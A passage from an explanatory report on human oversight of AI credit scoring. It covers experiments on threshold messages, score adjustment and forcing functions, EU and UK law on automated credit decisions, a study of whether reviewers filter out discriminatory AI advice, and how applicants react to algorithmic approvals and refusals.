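A lender can also try giving loan officers less information about a score, rather than adding explanations. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose replacing the exact score with a message that the applicant is above or below a threshold. This can stop mistakes in weighing evidence from changing a person's decision. It cannot help someone who weighs evidence perfectly, because the message contains less information than the score.

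### A message instead of a number

In the earlier example, 10% of applicants default and the cutoff is 16.7%. The officer who gives the score only half the weight it deserves treats a 20% risk as 14.3% and wrongly approves the loan.

Now suppose the screen shows only "above the cutoff", and the officer knows that 40% of applicants with this message default. Their odds of default are 40 to 60, or 0.667, which is six times the odds for applicants in general. Giving the message half weight means multiplying by the square root of six, about 2.45:

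0.111 × 2.45 = 0.272

This corresponds to a risk of 21.4%. The officer still underrates the evidence, but now declines the loan.

The message works because it groups the applicant with much riskier people. When this officer sees exact scores, they wrongly approve only applicants with a risk between 16.7% and 26.5%, and they refuse anyone riskier. A single message covering both groups is strong enough to make the officer refuse both.

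The same display can prevent the opposite error. If one in five applicants is above the cutoff, the rest must default 2.5% of the time on average for the overall rate to be 10%. Another officer gives the score full weight but also counts a late payment that the score already includes, which doubles the officer's estimate of the odds of default.

| Officer's mistake | Risk according to the score | Estimate after seeing the exact score | Estimate after seeing the message |
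|---|---|---|---|
| gives the score half weight | 20% | 14.3%, wrongly approves | 21.4%, refuses |
| counts a late payment again | 14.3% | 25%, wrongly refuses | 4.9%, approves |

The second officer's new estimate is far too low, so the message improves the decision but not the estimate behind it. A lender that sets the interest rate or loan size according to risk still needs the exact score.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that people who double count overlapping information, by treating it as independent, can make worse decisions with an informative AI signal than without it.

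### Where to put the threshold

If the lender knew what an officer thought of each applicant, it could choose a threshold for each file. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, for an officer who weighs evidence badly, the best such threshold would always beat the exact score. In practice, the lender has to choose one threshold for all files. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best single threshold is usually close to the cutoff a rational person would use if they knew only the score. In the example, that cutoff is 16.7%.

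Moving the threshold changes the message for some applicants. If the lender raises it to 25%, an applicant with a 20% risk gets the message "below", and an officer who follows it approves a loan with an expected profit of 8 − 10 = −2. A very small move costs almost nothing, because applicants at the original threshold have an expected profit of zero.

Moving the threshold also changes how strong the warning is. "Above 25%" is more alarming than "above 16.7%", so it may persuade some officers who would ignore the weaker warning. But few people would react differently to thresholds of 16% and 17%. If a small move persuades hardly any more officers, the lender has little reason to depart from the ordinary cutoff.

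Very stubborn officers are an exception. An officer who gives the warning only a quarter of its proper weight estimates the risk at 14.8% and still approves the loan. To persuade this officer, the lender would have to raise the threshold until at least 54% of the applicants above it default. The officer would then refuse the riskiest applicants but still approve those between the old and new thresholds.

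### Fifty loans and five displays

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the idea in late 2024 with 149 American loan specialists, who had worked for an average of 12 years as loan officers, underwriters or processors. Each judged 50 real applications to Home Credit, an international lender, after judging ten for practice. The applications showed the loan size, the yearly payment, the applicant's age, income and time in their job, and three outside credit scores. The researchers knew which loans had been repaid on time, and had trained an AI model on data from 300,000 applicants.

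The specialists judged ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order. They saw no AI score, the exact score as a predicted chance of repayment, or a message that the score was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision, whether it was an approval or a refusal, so in theory the best threshold was 50%. The 30% and 70% thresholds were placebos to test whether any simple message would work as well.

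| What specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| no AI score | 68% |
| exact score | 70% |
| above or below 30% | 69% |
| above or below 50% | 74% |
| above or below 70% | 67% |
| (approving everyone) | 66% |
| (always following the AI) | 82% |

The 50% threshold beat the exact score by 4 percentage points and having no AI by 6. The placebo thresholds did no better than having no AI, so simplicity alone does not explain the improvement. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the 50% threshold than with the exact score, at an average of 43 seconds per application.

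The lead over the exact score is less certain than the lead over no AI. Specialists saw different applications in each condition, and accounting for this reduces the lead over the exact score to 2.9 points. About a third of the participants came from Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Prolific, a site for paid surveys. Without them, the adjusted lead is 1.8 points and could be due to chance.

### Which errors became rarer?

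Both kinds of error were rarer with the 50% threshold than with the exact score. Wrongful rejections fell from 15.2% to 11.8% of decisions, and bad approvals fell from 14.9% to 13.3%.

However, the applications that specialists judged with the 50% threshold included slightly fewer people who defaulted, so it is fairer to count each error as a share of the people it could affect. When specialists saw the exact score, they rejected 23% of applicants who would have repaid, compared with 17% when they saw the message. They approved 44% of defaulters with the exact score and 41% with the message, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the message reduces wrongful rejections, but weak evidence that it reduces bad approvals.

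The message helped most when the AI's prediction was uncertain. For scores between 34% and 66%, specialists were right 66% of the time with the message and 58% with the exact score. Without AI they were right 61% of the time, so showing the exact score in this range may have been worse than showing no score. None of the applicants with a score below 34% repaid on time, yet specialists who could see the exact score approved 13% of them.

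A threshold of 50% is right only if both errors cost the same. For a lender that earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default, the right threshold is an 83.3% chance of repayment. If this lender copied the experiment's 50% threshold, its message would favour applicants with a 40% risk of default, and lending to them would lose it an average of 14 per loan (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14).

### Who gained, and who wanted it?

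The message helped men more than women. After accounting for differences between applications, men's accuracy was 9.5 points higher with the 50% threshold than with no AI, and women's was 2.6 points higher. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that men are more willing to rely on AI. They also say that men and women did equally well without it, but in their unadjusted figures women were right 69.7% of the time and men 65.3%. With the message, both were right about 75% of the time, so some of the men's larger gain may be due to their lower accuracy without AI.

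A separate test measured automation neglect by asking participants to estimate the chance that a bicycle was defective after an inspector had classified it as defective. The inspector was a human in one version and an equally accurate AI in the other. The quarter of participants who gave the AI the most weight relative to the human did no better with the 50% threshold than with the exact score. The others did 4.4 points better with the threshold, which fits the idea that grouping scores helps people who underrate them.

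Dreyfuss and Hoong then used a statistical model to estimate which threshold would suit each specialist. The model kept 55% of specialists at the 50% threshold and moved 30% to the 70% threshold and 15% to the 30% threshold. It predicted that these changes would make decisions another 2.5 points more accurate. The prediction rests on only ten decisions per person in each condition, so some specialists may have seemed to suit a threshold by luck. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a direct test with 200 to 300 loan specialists for spring 2025. Their registration, last updated that May, contains no results.

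Letting specialists choose may not work as well. At the end of the first experiment, 69 asked for the exact score, 45 for a message and 35 for no AI. About half of those who had done best with one of the messages asked for the exact score. Those who chose a message were willing to give up an average of 3.8 cents of their 10-cent bonus for it. Many of them wanted a threshold above 50%, which Dreyfuss and Hoong think may come from training that teaches loan staff to look for clearly good applicants.

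### When the officer knows something extra

In this experiment, the specialists' own opinions added nothing to the AI's score in predicting repayment. Any display that persuaded people to follow the AI would therefore tend to make them more accurate, but the lender would have done better still by leaving the decision to the AI. The message is mainly useful where law or liability requires a person to decide.

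Showing an officer only whether an applicant is above the cutoff can do harm when the officer has evidence the model lacks. Suppose an applicant's score puts the risk of default at 20%, and the officer also has a letter that halves the odds of default. The letter lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.125, a risk of 11.1%, so the officer should approve the loan. If the officer sees only "above the cutoff", the starting odds are 0.667, a risk of 40%, and the letter lowers them to 0.333, a risk of 25%. The officer then refuses a loan the lender should have made, despite weighing the available evidence correctly.

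This might explain why *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found a different result when people checked facts with an AI's help. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that grouping the AI's predictions did not improve on showing them in full. The best policy was to let the AI decide where it was confident and give people the uncertain cases with the full prediction. Human judgment was valuable in that task, so people may have needed the exact prediction to combine it with what they knew. Even so, showing people the prediction in the uncertain cases added almost nothing compared with letting them decide without AI.

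An officer who can investigate further may need a different grouping. Suppose a review costs the lender 5 and always reveals whether the applicant would repay. For an applicant whose risk is below the 16.7% cutoff, the review is worthwhile if it avoids an expected loss of more than 5, which happens when the risk is above 10%. For an applicant above the cutoff, it is worthwhile if it recovers an expected profit of more than 5, which happens when the risk is below 50%. The most useful message is therefore "investigate if the risk is between 10% and 50%", although this groups applicants from both sides of the cutoff. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, reaches this kind of result with a more general model. Real reviews are less reliable, so the range would be narrower. The yellow light in German banks, which sends a file to an analyst, is a message of this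 type.

### The right to adjust

A lender can also let staff adjust the score. In three studies, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, and paid them for accuracy. People chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, and performed better as a result. This was true even when the researchers strictly limited the changes.

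Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe a less encouraging experiment in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. They asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict other people's results in a mathematics test. The students could use estimates from a statistical model or from other people, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% chose the model. The share was 7 percentage points higher when they could adjust it.

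But the adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust the estimates with large errors, they tended to make smaller changes. They therefore failed at a human supervisor's main task of catching the worst mistakes.

The two results are compatible because the participants had different alternatives. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who turned the algorithm down used their own forecasts, which were worse, so greater uptake improved accuracy. The students who turned the model down got equally good estimates from humans, so greater uptake did not improve their accuracy.

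Whether the right to adjust helps a lender depends on how many officers it persuades to use the algorithm. Suppose officers' estimates of an applicant's risk are off by 8 percentage points when they work alone, by 4 when they copy the algorithm and by 5 when they use it but adjust it. If half of them would use a fixed algorithm, the average error is 6 points. If the right to adjust increases that share by 7 percentage points, as it did among the students, the average error rises to 0.57 × 5 + 0.43 × 8 = 6.3 points. The lender gains only if more than two thirds of officers use the adjustable algorithm. If staff have to use the score anyway, the right to adjust helps only when their adjustments add better information, as they sometimes did at the suppliers with a slider for credit lines.

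Limiting the size of officers' adjustments reduces the harm from bad ones but also prevents the most valuable corrections. With a limit of 3 percentage points, an officer could turn a refusal into an approval only for applicants with an estimated risk below 19.7%. An applicant whose estimate is 26% because someone else's unpaid bill was recorded as theirs would still get a refusal. The lender would need a separate procedure for errors in the data.

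### Thinking before looking

Other measures are meant to make people think about a recommendation before they accept it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such measures in an online experiment with 199 lay people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

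Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The researchers call the last three procedures cognitive forcing functions. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general opinion of how good the AI is.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were immediately shown its suggestion followed it 64% of the time. With the forcing procedures, the figure fell to 48%. The share who found the right ingredient in these cases rose from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% among people without any AI.

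Overall, however, people found the right ingredient about equally often, 56% of the time without the forcing procedures and 57% with them. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of the cases, these averages imply that people did worse with the procedures when the AI was right, finding the ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%. The procedures seem to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance.

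Participants also found the forcing procedures more complex. Across all the designs, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a lender that chose a display based on staff preference might choose badly. The procedures mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using them only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This would also save time, since a 30-second wait would add about 70% to the 43 seconds the loan specialists spent on an application.

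There is less evidence for these procedures in lending. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, lay people who estimated first were slightly more accurate. Dreyfuss and Hoong had specialists record an estimate before seeing the AI's signal in a randomly chosen majority of cases. They found no significant effect on how many loans specialists approved or on their average estimate of repayment. Estimating first could still help, because specialists can approve the same number of loans while giving more of them to people who will repay.

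### Choosing a measure for the error

A threshold message encourages officers to follow the algorithm, while a forcing procedure encourages them to question it. In the earlier example of 100 applications, the algorithm recommended approving 30 that the officer wanted to refuse, and it was right about 20 of them. Each loan that is repaid earns a profit of 10, and each default loses 50. Suppose a threshold message makes the officer accept more of the algorithm's advice, both right and wrong, and a forcing procedure makes the officer accept less of both.

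| Measure | Right advice accepted (of 20) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Right decisions (of 100) | Profit on disputed loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 3 | 75 | −70 |
| threshold message | 14 | 6 | 78 | −160 |
| forcing procedure | 6 | 1 | 75 | +10 |

The numbers are invented, but the changes in accuracy resemble those in the two experiments. The threshold message prevents six wrongful rejections and causes three bad approvals, so the officer becomes more accurate but the lender's profit falls. The forcing procedure causes two wrongful rejections and prevents two bad approvals, so accuracy stays the same and the lender's profit rises. If the algorithm had recommended refusal in these disputes and the officer had wanted to approve, the message would instead have reduced bad approvals and caused some wrongful rejections.

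Much of the loss in this example comes from a badly chosen cutoff. With a cutoff suited to these costs, the algorithm would not recommend approval for a group in which a third of the borrowers default. A lender should check that its cutoff reflects what each error costs before it uses a message to make staff follow the algorithm more closely. The effect of the right to adjust is harder to show in such a table, because officers can use it to correct either error or to make either one worse.

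## Does human review protect applicants, as the law assumes?

Lenders use the displays and procedures described so far mainly to make better loans, but legislators require human review to protect applicants from wrong or discriminatory refusals. Review can do this only if reviewers notice such refusals and reverse them, without adding unfair ones of their own.

### The right to a human decision

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). As Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Article 22 works as a general ban on decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

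The ban has three exceptions. A lender may leave the decision to a computer if this is necessary for a contract, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if the law allows it. Applicants can then give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to step in. So the GDPR provides for two kinds of human review: one before every decision, which takes the decision outside the ban, and one afterwards, for applicants who ask.

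Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers information beyond the computer's output. By this test, a red light at a German bank may amount to an automated refusal even if an employee tells the applicant, because front-desk staff have effectively no discretion.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to credit bureaus in its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting her score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could go unprotected, since the bureau would not be making the decision and the lender might not know how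 the bureau had calculated the score.

How much lenders rely on a score is therefore now a legal question, but the Court did not set a percentage. Reliance is also hard to measure from lenders' records, which rarely show what staff would have decided without the score.

Levitina points out that a lender that involves a person in every decision can argue that Article 22 does not apply. On a narrow reading, the lender then does not have to tell applicants that it uses an algorithm, and applicants who don't know this can hardly complain that the person's review was a formality.

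### What applies in December 2026

The EU's AI Act classifies AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or calculates their credit score as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. The article does not mention the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion.

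These duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days before then moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Technical standards and national supervision were running late, according to the preamble of the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment also relaxes a duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

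The European Union's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit fills part of the gap with a newer right, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision. The European Parliament describes this right as applying whenever the assessment involves such processing, so it covers cases in which an employee makes the final decision, which Article 22 may not.

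The EU directive excludes mortgages and loans of more than €100,000. Member states have to write it into their own laws, so an applicant's exact rights depend on the country. The right to human review is only a few weeks old, and nobody has had time to measure how many refusals it reverses.

The laws also differ in which technology they cover. The AI Act does not apply to software that only carries out rules written by people, and some experts described the German traffic light as software of this kind. The GDPR and the consumer credit directive apply to automated processing whether or not it involves AI.

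The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 but relaxed it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Lenders there can generally automate important decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. They must still tell applicants about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention.

In the United States, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the credit bureau to investigate when they dispute a mistake in their credit report. Neither law gives them a general right to have a person at the lender reconsider the decision. An applicant whose report lists someone else's unpaid bill can therefore have the report corrected, but cannot insist that a loan officer read the letter that proves the mistake.

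### Twelve pairs of borrowers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, and the longer report mentioned earlier gives more detail.

The team first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each received a "loan" of 100 units, worth €4.30, which automatically grew to 300. They could then send back any amount, and on average they returned 108. They also added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, as a test of how well they would do a job.

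The team used these results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" model considered six facts about an applicant: gender, nationality, age, education, income and the score on a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence, which the team called an interview. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. (This does not guarantee equal results for men and women, since income, for example, may differ between them. The team had tried software that corrects for such differences, but could not get it to work well for gender and nationality at once.)

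The participants were 1,411 professionals in the two countries, who made their decisions in the summer of 2023. Half worked in banking and chose whom to lend to, and half worked in human resources (HR) and chose whom to hire. Each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 participants to work alone, 474 to work with the fair AI and 477 with the generic one.

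Participants with an AI saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, warning those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate and telling those with the fair AI that relying on it would ensure they did not. Bankers earned more if the applicants they chose sent back more money.

Participants hardly followed either AI. Even when an AI gave one applicant a much better overall grade than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, although the team had predicted they would be.

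The table gives the average amount that bankers' chosen applicants sent back on a loan of 100 units.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Bankers without an AI did about as well as if they had chosen at random, and those with an AI did no better. Following the generic AI would have raised their profit from about 10 units to about 20.

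### A weak influence in the wrong direction

The generic AI still affected whom participants chose. Without an AI, participants as a whole favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, choices shifted towards men and away from Italians, and the shift away from Italians was larger among Italian participants, who had shown no such preference when they worked alone.

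Gaudeul and colleagues are inconsistent about how far the generic AI shifted choices between men and women. Their conference paper describes a reversal from discrimination against men to discrimination against women, but one part of their longer report describes only a reduction in discrimination against men. In both accounts, the shift favored men.

These results combine bankers and HR staff, but bankers who worked alone showed no preference by gender or nationality and gave more weight to income instead. The original preference for women must therefore have come mainly from HR staff, so the experiment provides weaker evidence about discrimination in lending than its size suggests.

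Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not prevent discrimination by an AI. This is true, but they compare people who had an AI with people who did not, whereas Article 22 concerns the alternative of a computer deciding alone.

Suppose a lender has 100 pairs of applicants, each with a man and a woman who are equally likely to repay, and reviewers choose one person from each pair for a loan. Without an AI, they would choose 50 women. If an AI recommends the man every time and reviewers follow it 55% of the time, they choose 45 women, so five women lose a loan because of the AI. If the AI decided alone, it would choose no women, and 50 would lose a loan.

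By that standard, review probably did protect applicants in the experiment, because the generic AI strongly favoured men and participants mostly ignored it. But they ignored the fair AI just as much. Giving every recommendation little weight reduces the effect of a model's accuracy as well as its bias, and the bankers gave up nearly all the profit that either AI seemed to offer. To serve the law's purpose, reviewers would have to reject the unfair recommendations and accept the others.

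The example also shows a limit of the SCHUFA judgment. Reviewers who follow an AI 55% of the time do not draw strongly on it, so Article 22 would probably not apply to the AI's output. Yet if a large bank made 10,000 such decisions, 500 women would lose a loan. They would have to rely on anti-discrimination law, but in any single file the reviewer's choice would look like independent judgment.

### Aversion, or something milder?

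Gaudeul and colleagues report algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Several of their results fit this interpretation. The bankers' own judgment was no better than chance, and they made little use of advice that seemed better.

However, the AI's advantage is uncertain. The team used cross-validation, repeatedly training the models on most of the data and testing them on the rest, and found that the generic lending model was right 92% of the time and the fair one 85%. But they did not set aside a separate group for a final test, and they acknowledge that the models may do less well on new people. The bankers were choosing among the same 528 applicants whose behaviour had been used to develop the models. A model can do better on people whose data it was trained on, so the 120 units that the generic AI's recommendations would have earned may be too high. If the AI's real advantage was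 small, the bankers gave up little by ignoring it.

The experiment also had no group that received the same recommendations from a human adviser. People often give advice too little weight, whoever it comes from, so the results do not show that participants objected to algorithms in particular. Some decisions did shift toward the discriminatory AI's recommendations, despite a clear warning. The conference paper's introduction describes this as a sign that automation bias matters too, but its conclusion does not.

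A second claim is that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Before seeing any applicants, participants stated which characteristics they valued and which type of person they preferred. Those who said they preferred women or Italians chose them more often. This link was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

Participants chose much as they would have without the fair AI, so it did not cause their discrimination. German participants, for instance, favoured German applicants to the same extent with the fair AI as when they worked alone. Its output included no grade for nationality, and so gave them no reason to drop the preference. The team had also worried that a biased person might use a fair AI's accurate estimates as a starting point and then discriminate more precisely, but found no sign of this.

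Participants had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who reported relying on the AI more did not follow it significantly more often. Participants also rated the generic AI and the fair AI as equally fair, although the researchers had told them how the two differed. Article 14 intends reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but these results mean that a lender cannot check this awareness by asking reviewers how much they rely on the system.

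### What the trust game leaves out

The experiment's "loans" differed from bank loans in ways that affect what it can show about human review. Every borrower ended up with 300 units and could easily repay 100. The bankers therefore had to guess who would be honest or generous enough to repay, whereas loan officers mostly judge who will have the money. Professional experience may have helped little with this, which could explain why the bankers did no better than chance.

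Bankers also had to choose exactly one applicant from each pair, so the experiment had no approval cutoff and did not measure wrongful rejections in the usual sense.

More importantly, participants saw only facts that the AI also had. They could not call an applicant, open a letter or hear the applicant's side, which are things a person reviewing a refusal under Article 22 or the consumer credit directive is supposed to do. The experiment therefore tests whether people can filter bias out of a stream of recommendations, and we learn little from it about how well they handle a complaint about one decision.

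The team also interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with some of them. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent a profession, but it is plausible that reviewers defer to their employer, since they work for the lender but are legally expected to protect the applicant.

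### When the reviewer is biased

Some reviewers may treat applicants less equally than the model does. In *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, the microlending study mentioned earlier, evaluators favoured women. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated two sources of bias by following repeat applicants.

Suppose a man has a 15% chance of default and the lender's cutoff is 16.7%, so the lender should approve him. One evaluator believes that men are riskier than they are, estimates his risk at 20% and refuses him. Hu and colleagues call this belief-based bias. In preference-based bias, another evaluator correctly estimates 15% but is less willing to lend to men, accepts only those with a risk below 12%, and so also refuses him.

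Experience can correct only belief-based bias. Hu and colleagues found that this bias shrank over time as evaluators saw who repaid. The second evaluator already has the right estimate, so repayment records cannot correct that evaluator's bias. The first evaluator learns only from men who got a loan, so an evaluator who refuses nearly all men will learn slowly.

They measured fairness in two ways. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 80 in each group would repay. An evaluator approves 50 men, 45 of whom would repay, and 65 women, 56 of whom would repay. Demographic parity compares the approval rates, which are 50% for men and 65% for women. Equal opportunity compares the approval rates among people who would repay, which are 56% for men (45 of 80) and 70% for women (56 of 80). The evaluator fails both tests, and the lender loses the profit it would have made on the rejected men who would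 have repaid.

Removing either bias improved fairness on both measures, and profits rose because the platform approved more men who repaid. These results come from simulations and depend on an econometric model of evaluators' beliefs and preferences, which nobody can observe directly.

Hu and colleagues then trained machine-learning models on data from the evaluators' decisions. The models inherited the bias, but generally in a weaker form. Removing the evaluators' bias from the training data made the models fairer still, especially towards new applicants. A lender that asks the original evaluators to correct such a model could therefore bring back some of the bias that the model had reduced. (In the pretrial cases described earlier, too, lay people gave a model's warnings more weight for black defendants than for white ones.)

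Hu and colleagues suggest that lenders reduce their human evaluators' bias and have them assess new applicants, while models assess returning ones. The law, by contrast, gives every applicant the same right to human review. Lenders would also need a way to reduce evaluators' bias in practice, which is harder than removing it in a simulation.

### Conditions for a useful review

These results may reflect badly organised review rather than a failure of review itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes this view in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). The EDPS accepts that adding a person often achieves little, and adopts four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to override the system, enough information to judge its output, the authority to disagree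 with it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS also recommends enough time and training for reviewers, and regular outside audits.

Its examples of failure come mostly from outside lending. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and no clear rules about when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. In Australia, social security staff were responsible for checking automated debt notices sent to welfare recipients, but many let them through without a proper review because staff targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

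Banks can create similar pressure, as the Chinese lender did by displaying everyone's approvals on a large screen.

Researchers have tested some of these conditions, but they usually measured the lender's results rather than the applicant's protection. The suppliers' slider tested authority, with mixed results. The evidence on time comes from comparing loan officers' busy and quiet periods, not from randomly giving some reviewers more time. Feedback helped people with reasoning questions but not with loans. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias. Merely telling people to verify had no effect in Skitka's experiment.

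Rules for when reviewers should override an AI have the least evidence behind them. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend clear guidelines, and their interviewees asked for them, but no group in the experiment received any. It would be easy to test a rule that reviewers override the AI when the file contains a document the system has not processed. Telling them to override unfair recommendations would probably change little, because participants rated the discriminatory AI as fair.

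Levitina argues that the law neglects the quality of the reviewer. The GDPR makes the lender responsible for meaningful review but sets no standards for the reviewer's performance. She proposes that companies assess their reviewers' skills and decisions along with the algorithm, since both contribute to the result. The AI Act will require lenders to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) note in *Better together?* that the Act does not specify how long oversight should last and barely addresses how organisations should arrange it.

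They also give two reasons for human review that do not depend on better predictions. First, a person can consider circumstances that a standard procedure leaves out, as the German adviser did for the man who was ten months from his pension. Second, a person, unlike a computer, can be held accountable for a decision. However, the EDPS warns that organisations may blame the reviewer for failures caused by poor design, unrealistic workloads or missing information.

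The EDPS suggests that organisations treat a system as if it made the decisions itself when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. This resembles the Court's reasoning about SCHUFA, although the EDPS does not offer its paper as a legal interpretation. A lender would then have to make sure the score was accurate and fair before anyone reviewed it, rather than count on its staff to catch mistakes.

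An auditor can't tell whether human review works from the number of overrides alone. The EDPS mentions an audit of a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have accepted the recommendations carelessly, or they may have checked them carefully and agreed because the system was good.

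Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, and 50 of the refusals result from errors in the data. One reviewer reverses 50 refusals at random, which corrects two or three of the errors. Another reads the files and reverses exactly the 50 that are wrong. Both have an override rate of 5%, so an auditor would have to reopen a sample of the files, including refusals the reviewers upheld, to tell them apart.

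## Do applicants trust a credit decision made by an algorithm?

A loan officer receives hundreds of scores as advice and can decide how much weight to give each one. An applicant receives one decision and can accept it, contest it or go to another lender. Many European applicants can also ask for a person to reconsider a refusal, but this helps only those who suspect something is wrong.

An applicant who trusts an algorithm too much may accept a refusal that was based on a namesake's unpaid bill. They lose the loan, and the error stays on record for the next lender to find. An applicant who trusts too little may spend weeks contesting a justified refusal, or avoid a lender whose algorithm would have approved them at a lower rate. Most of the research measures how people feel about a decision, and less of it tests whether they can tell if the decision is correct.

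### Good news from a computer

*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of how people react to decisions about themselves. In most of them, participants learned whether a company had accepted or rejected their application, such as one for a loan or a membership, and whether a person or an algorithm had made the decision. They then rated the company.

Customers rated a company lower, and were less likely to recommend it, when an algorithm rather than a person had approved their request. When the company rejected their request, it made little difference whether an algorithm or a person had decided. Most managers had expected customers to mind a rejection more if it came from an algorithm, and not to care who approved them, according to *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, the researchers' own summary of their work in MIT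 Sloan Management Review.

Yalcin and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people explain their successes and failures. Successful applicants like to think that they deserved the loan. This is easier if a person approved it, because they expect a person to recognise their merits and an algorithm to reduce them to numbers. Unsuccessful applicants protect their self-esteem by blaming the decision-maker, and they can do this in either case, by accusing a loan officer of bias or an algorithm of ignoring what is special about them.

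Participants did not seem to treat an algorithm's approval as better evidence than a person's that the applicant deserved the loan. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people could have reasoned this way, on the grounds that algorithms are more objective.

If refused applicants blame whoever made the decision, their annoyance is a poor guide to whether the refusal was wrong. A lender that compares complaints about its algorithm with complaints about its staff may therefore learn little about which makes more mistakes. The ratings also do not show what people would do next, since someone who resents a refusal may not contest it.

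The team tested ways to make people react more warmly to approvals by an algorithm. Telling customers that an employee monitored the algorithm did little to help. In a study about joining a country club, people felt about as good about the club whether a humanlike algorithm called Sam or a person called Sam accepted them. People who were not told who had decided reacted as if a human had, so a company can please its customers by not disclosing its algorithm. MIT Sloan Management Review describes this as an ethical dilemma.

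### What people choose when the price differs

In an experiment reported in *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, Xu and Qi found that bank customers generally preferred human loan officers, whom they considered more humane and trustworthy than algorithms. Customers were more willing to accept an algorithm if they found its decision process understandable, and a friendly, interactive design also helped somewhat.

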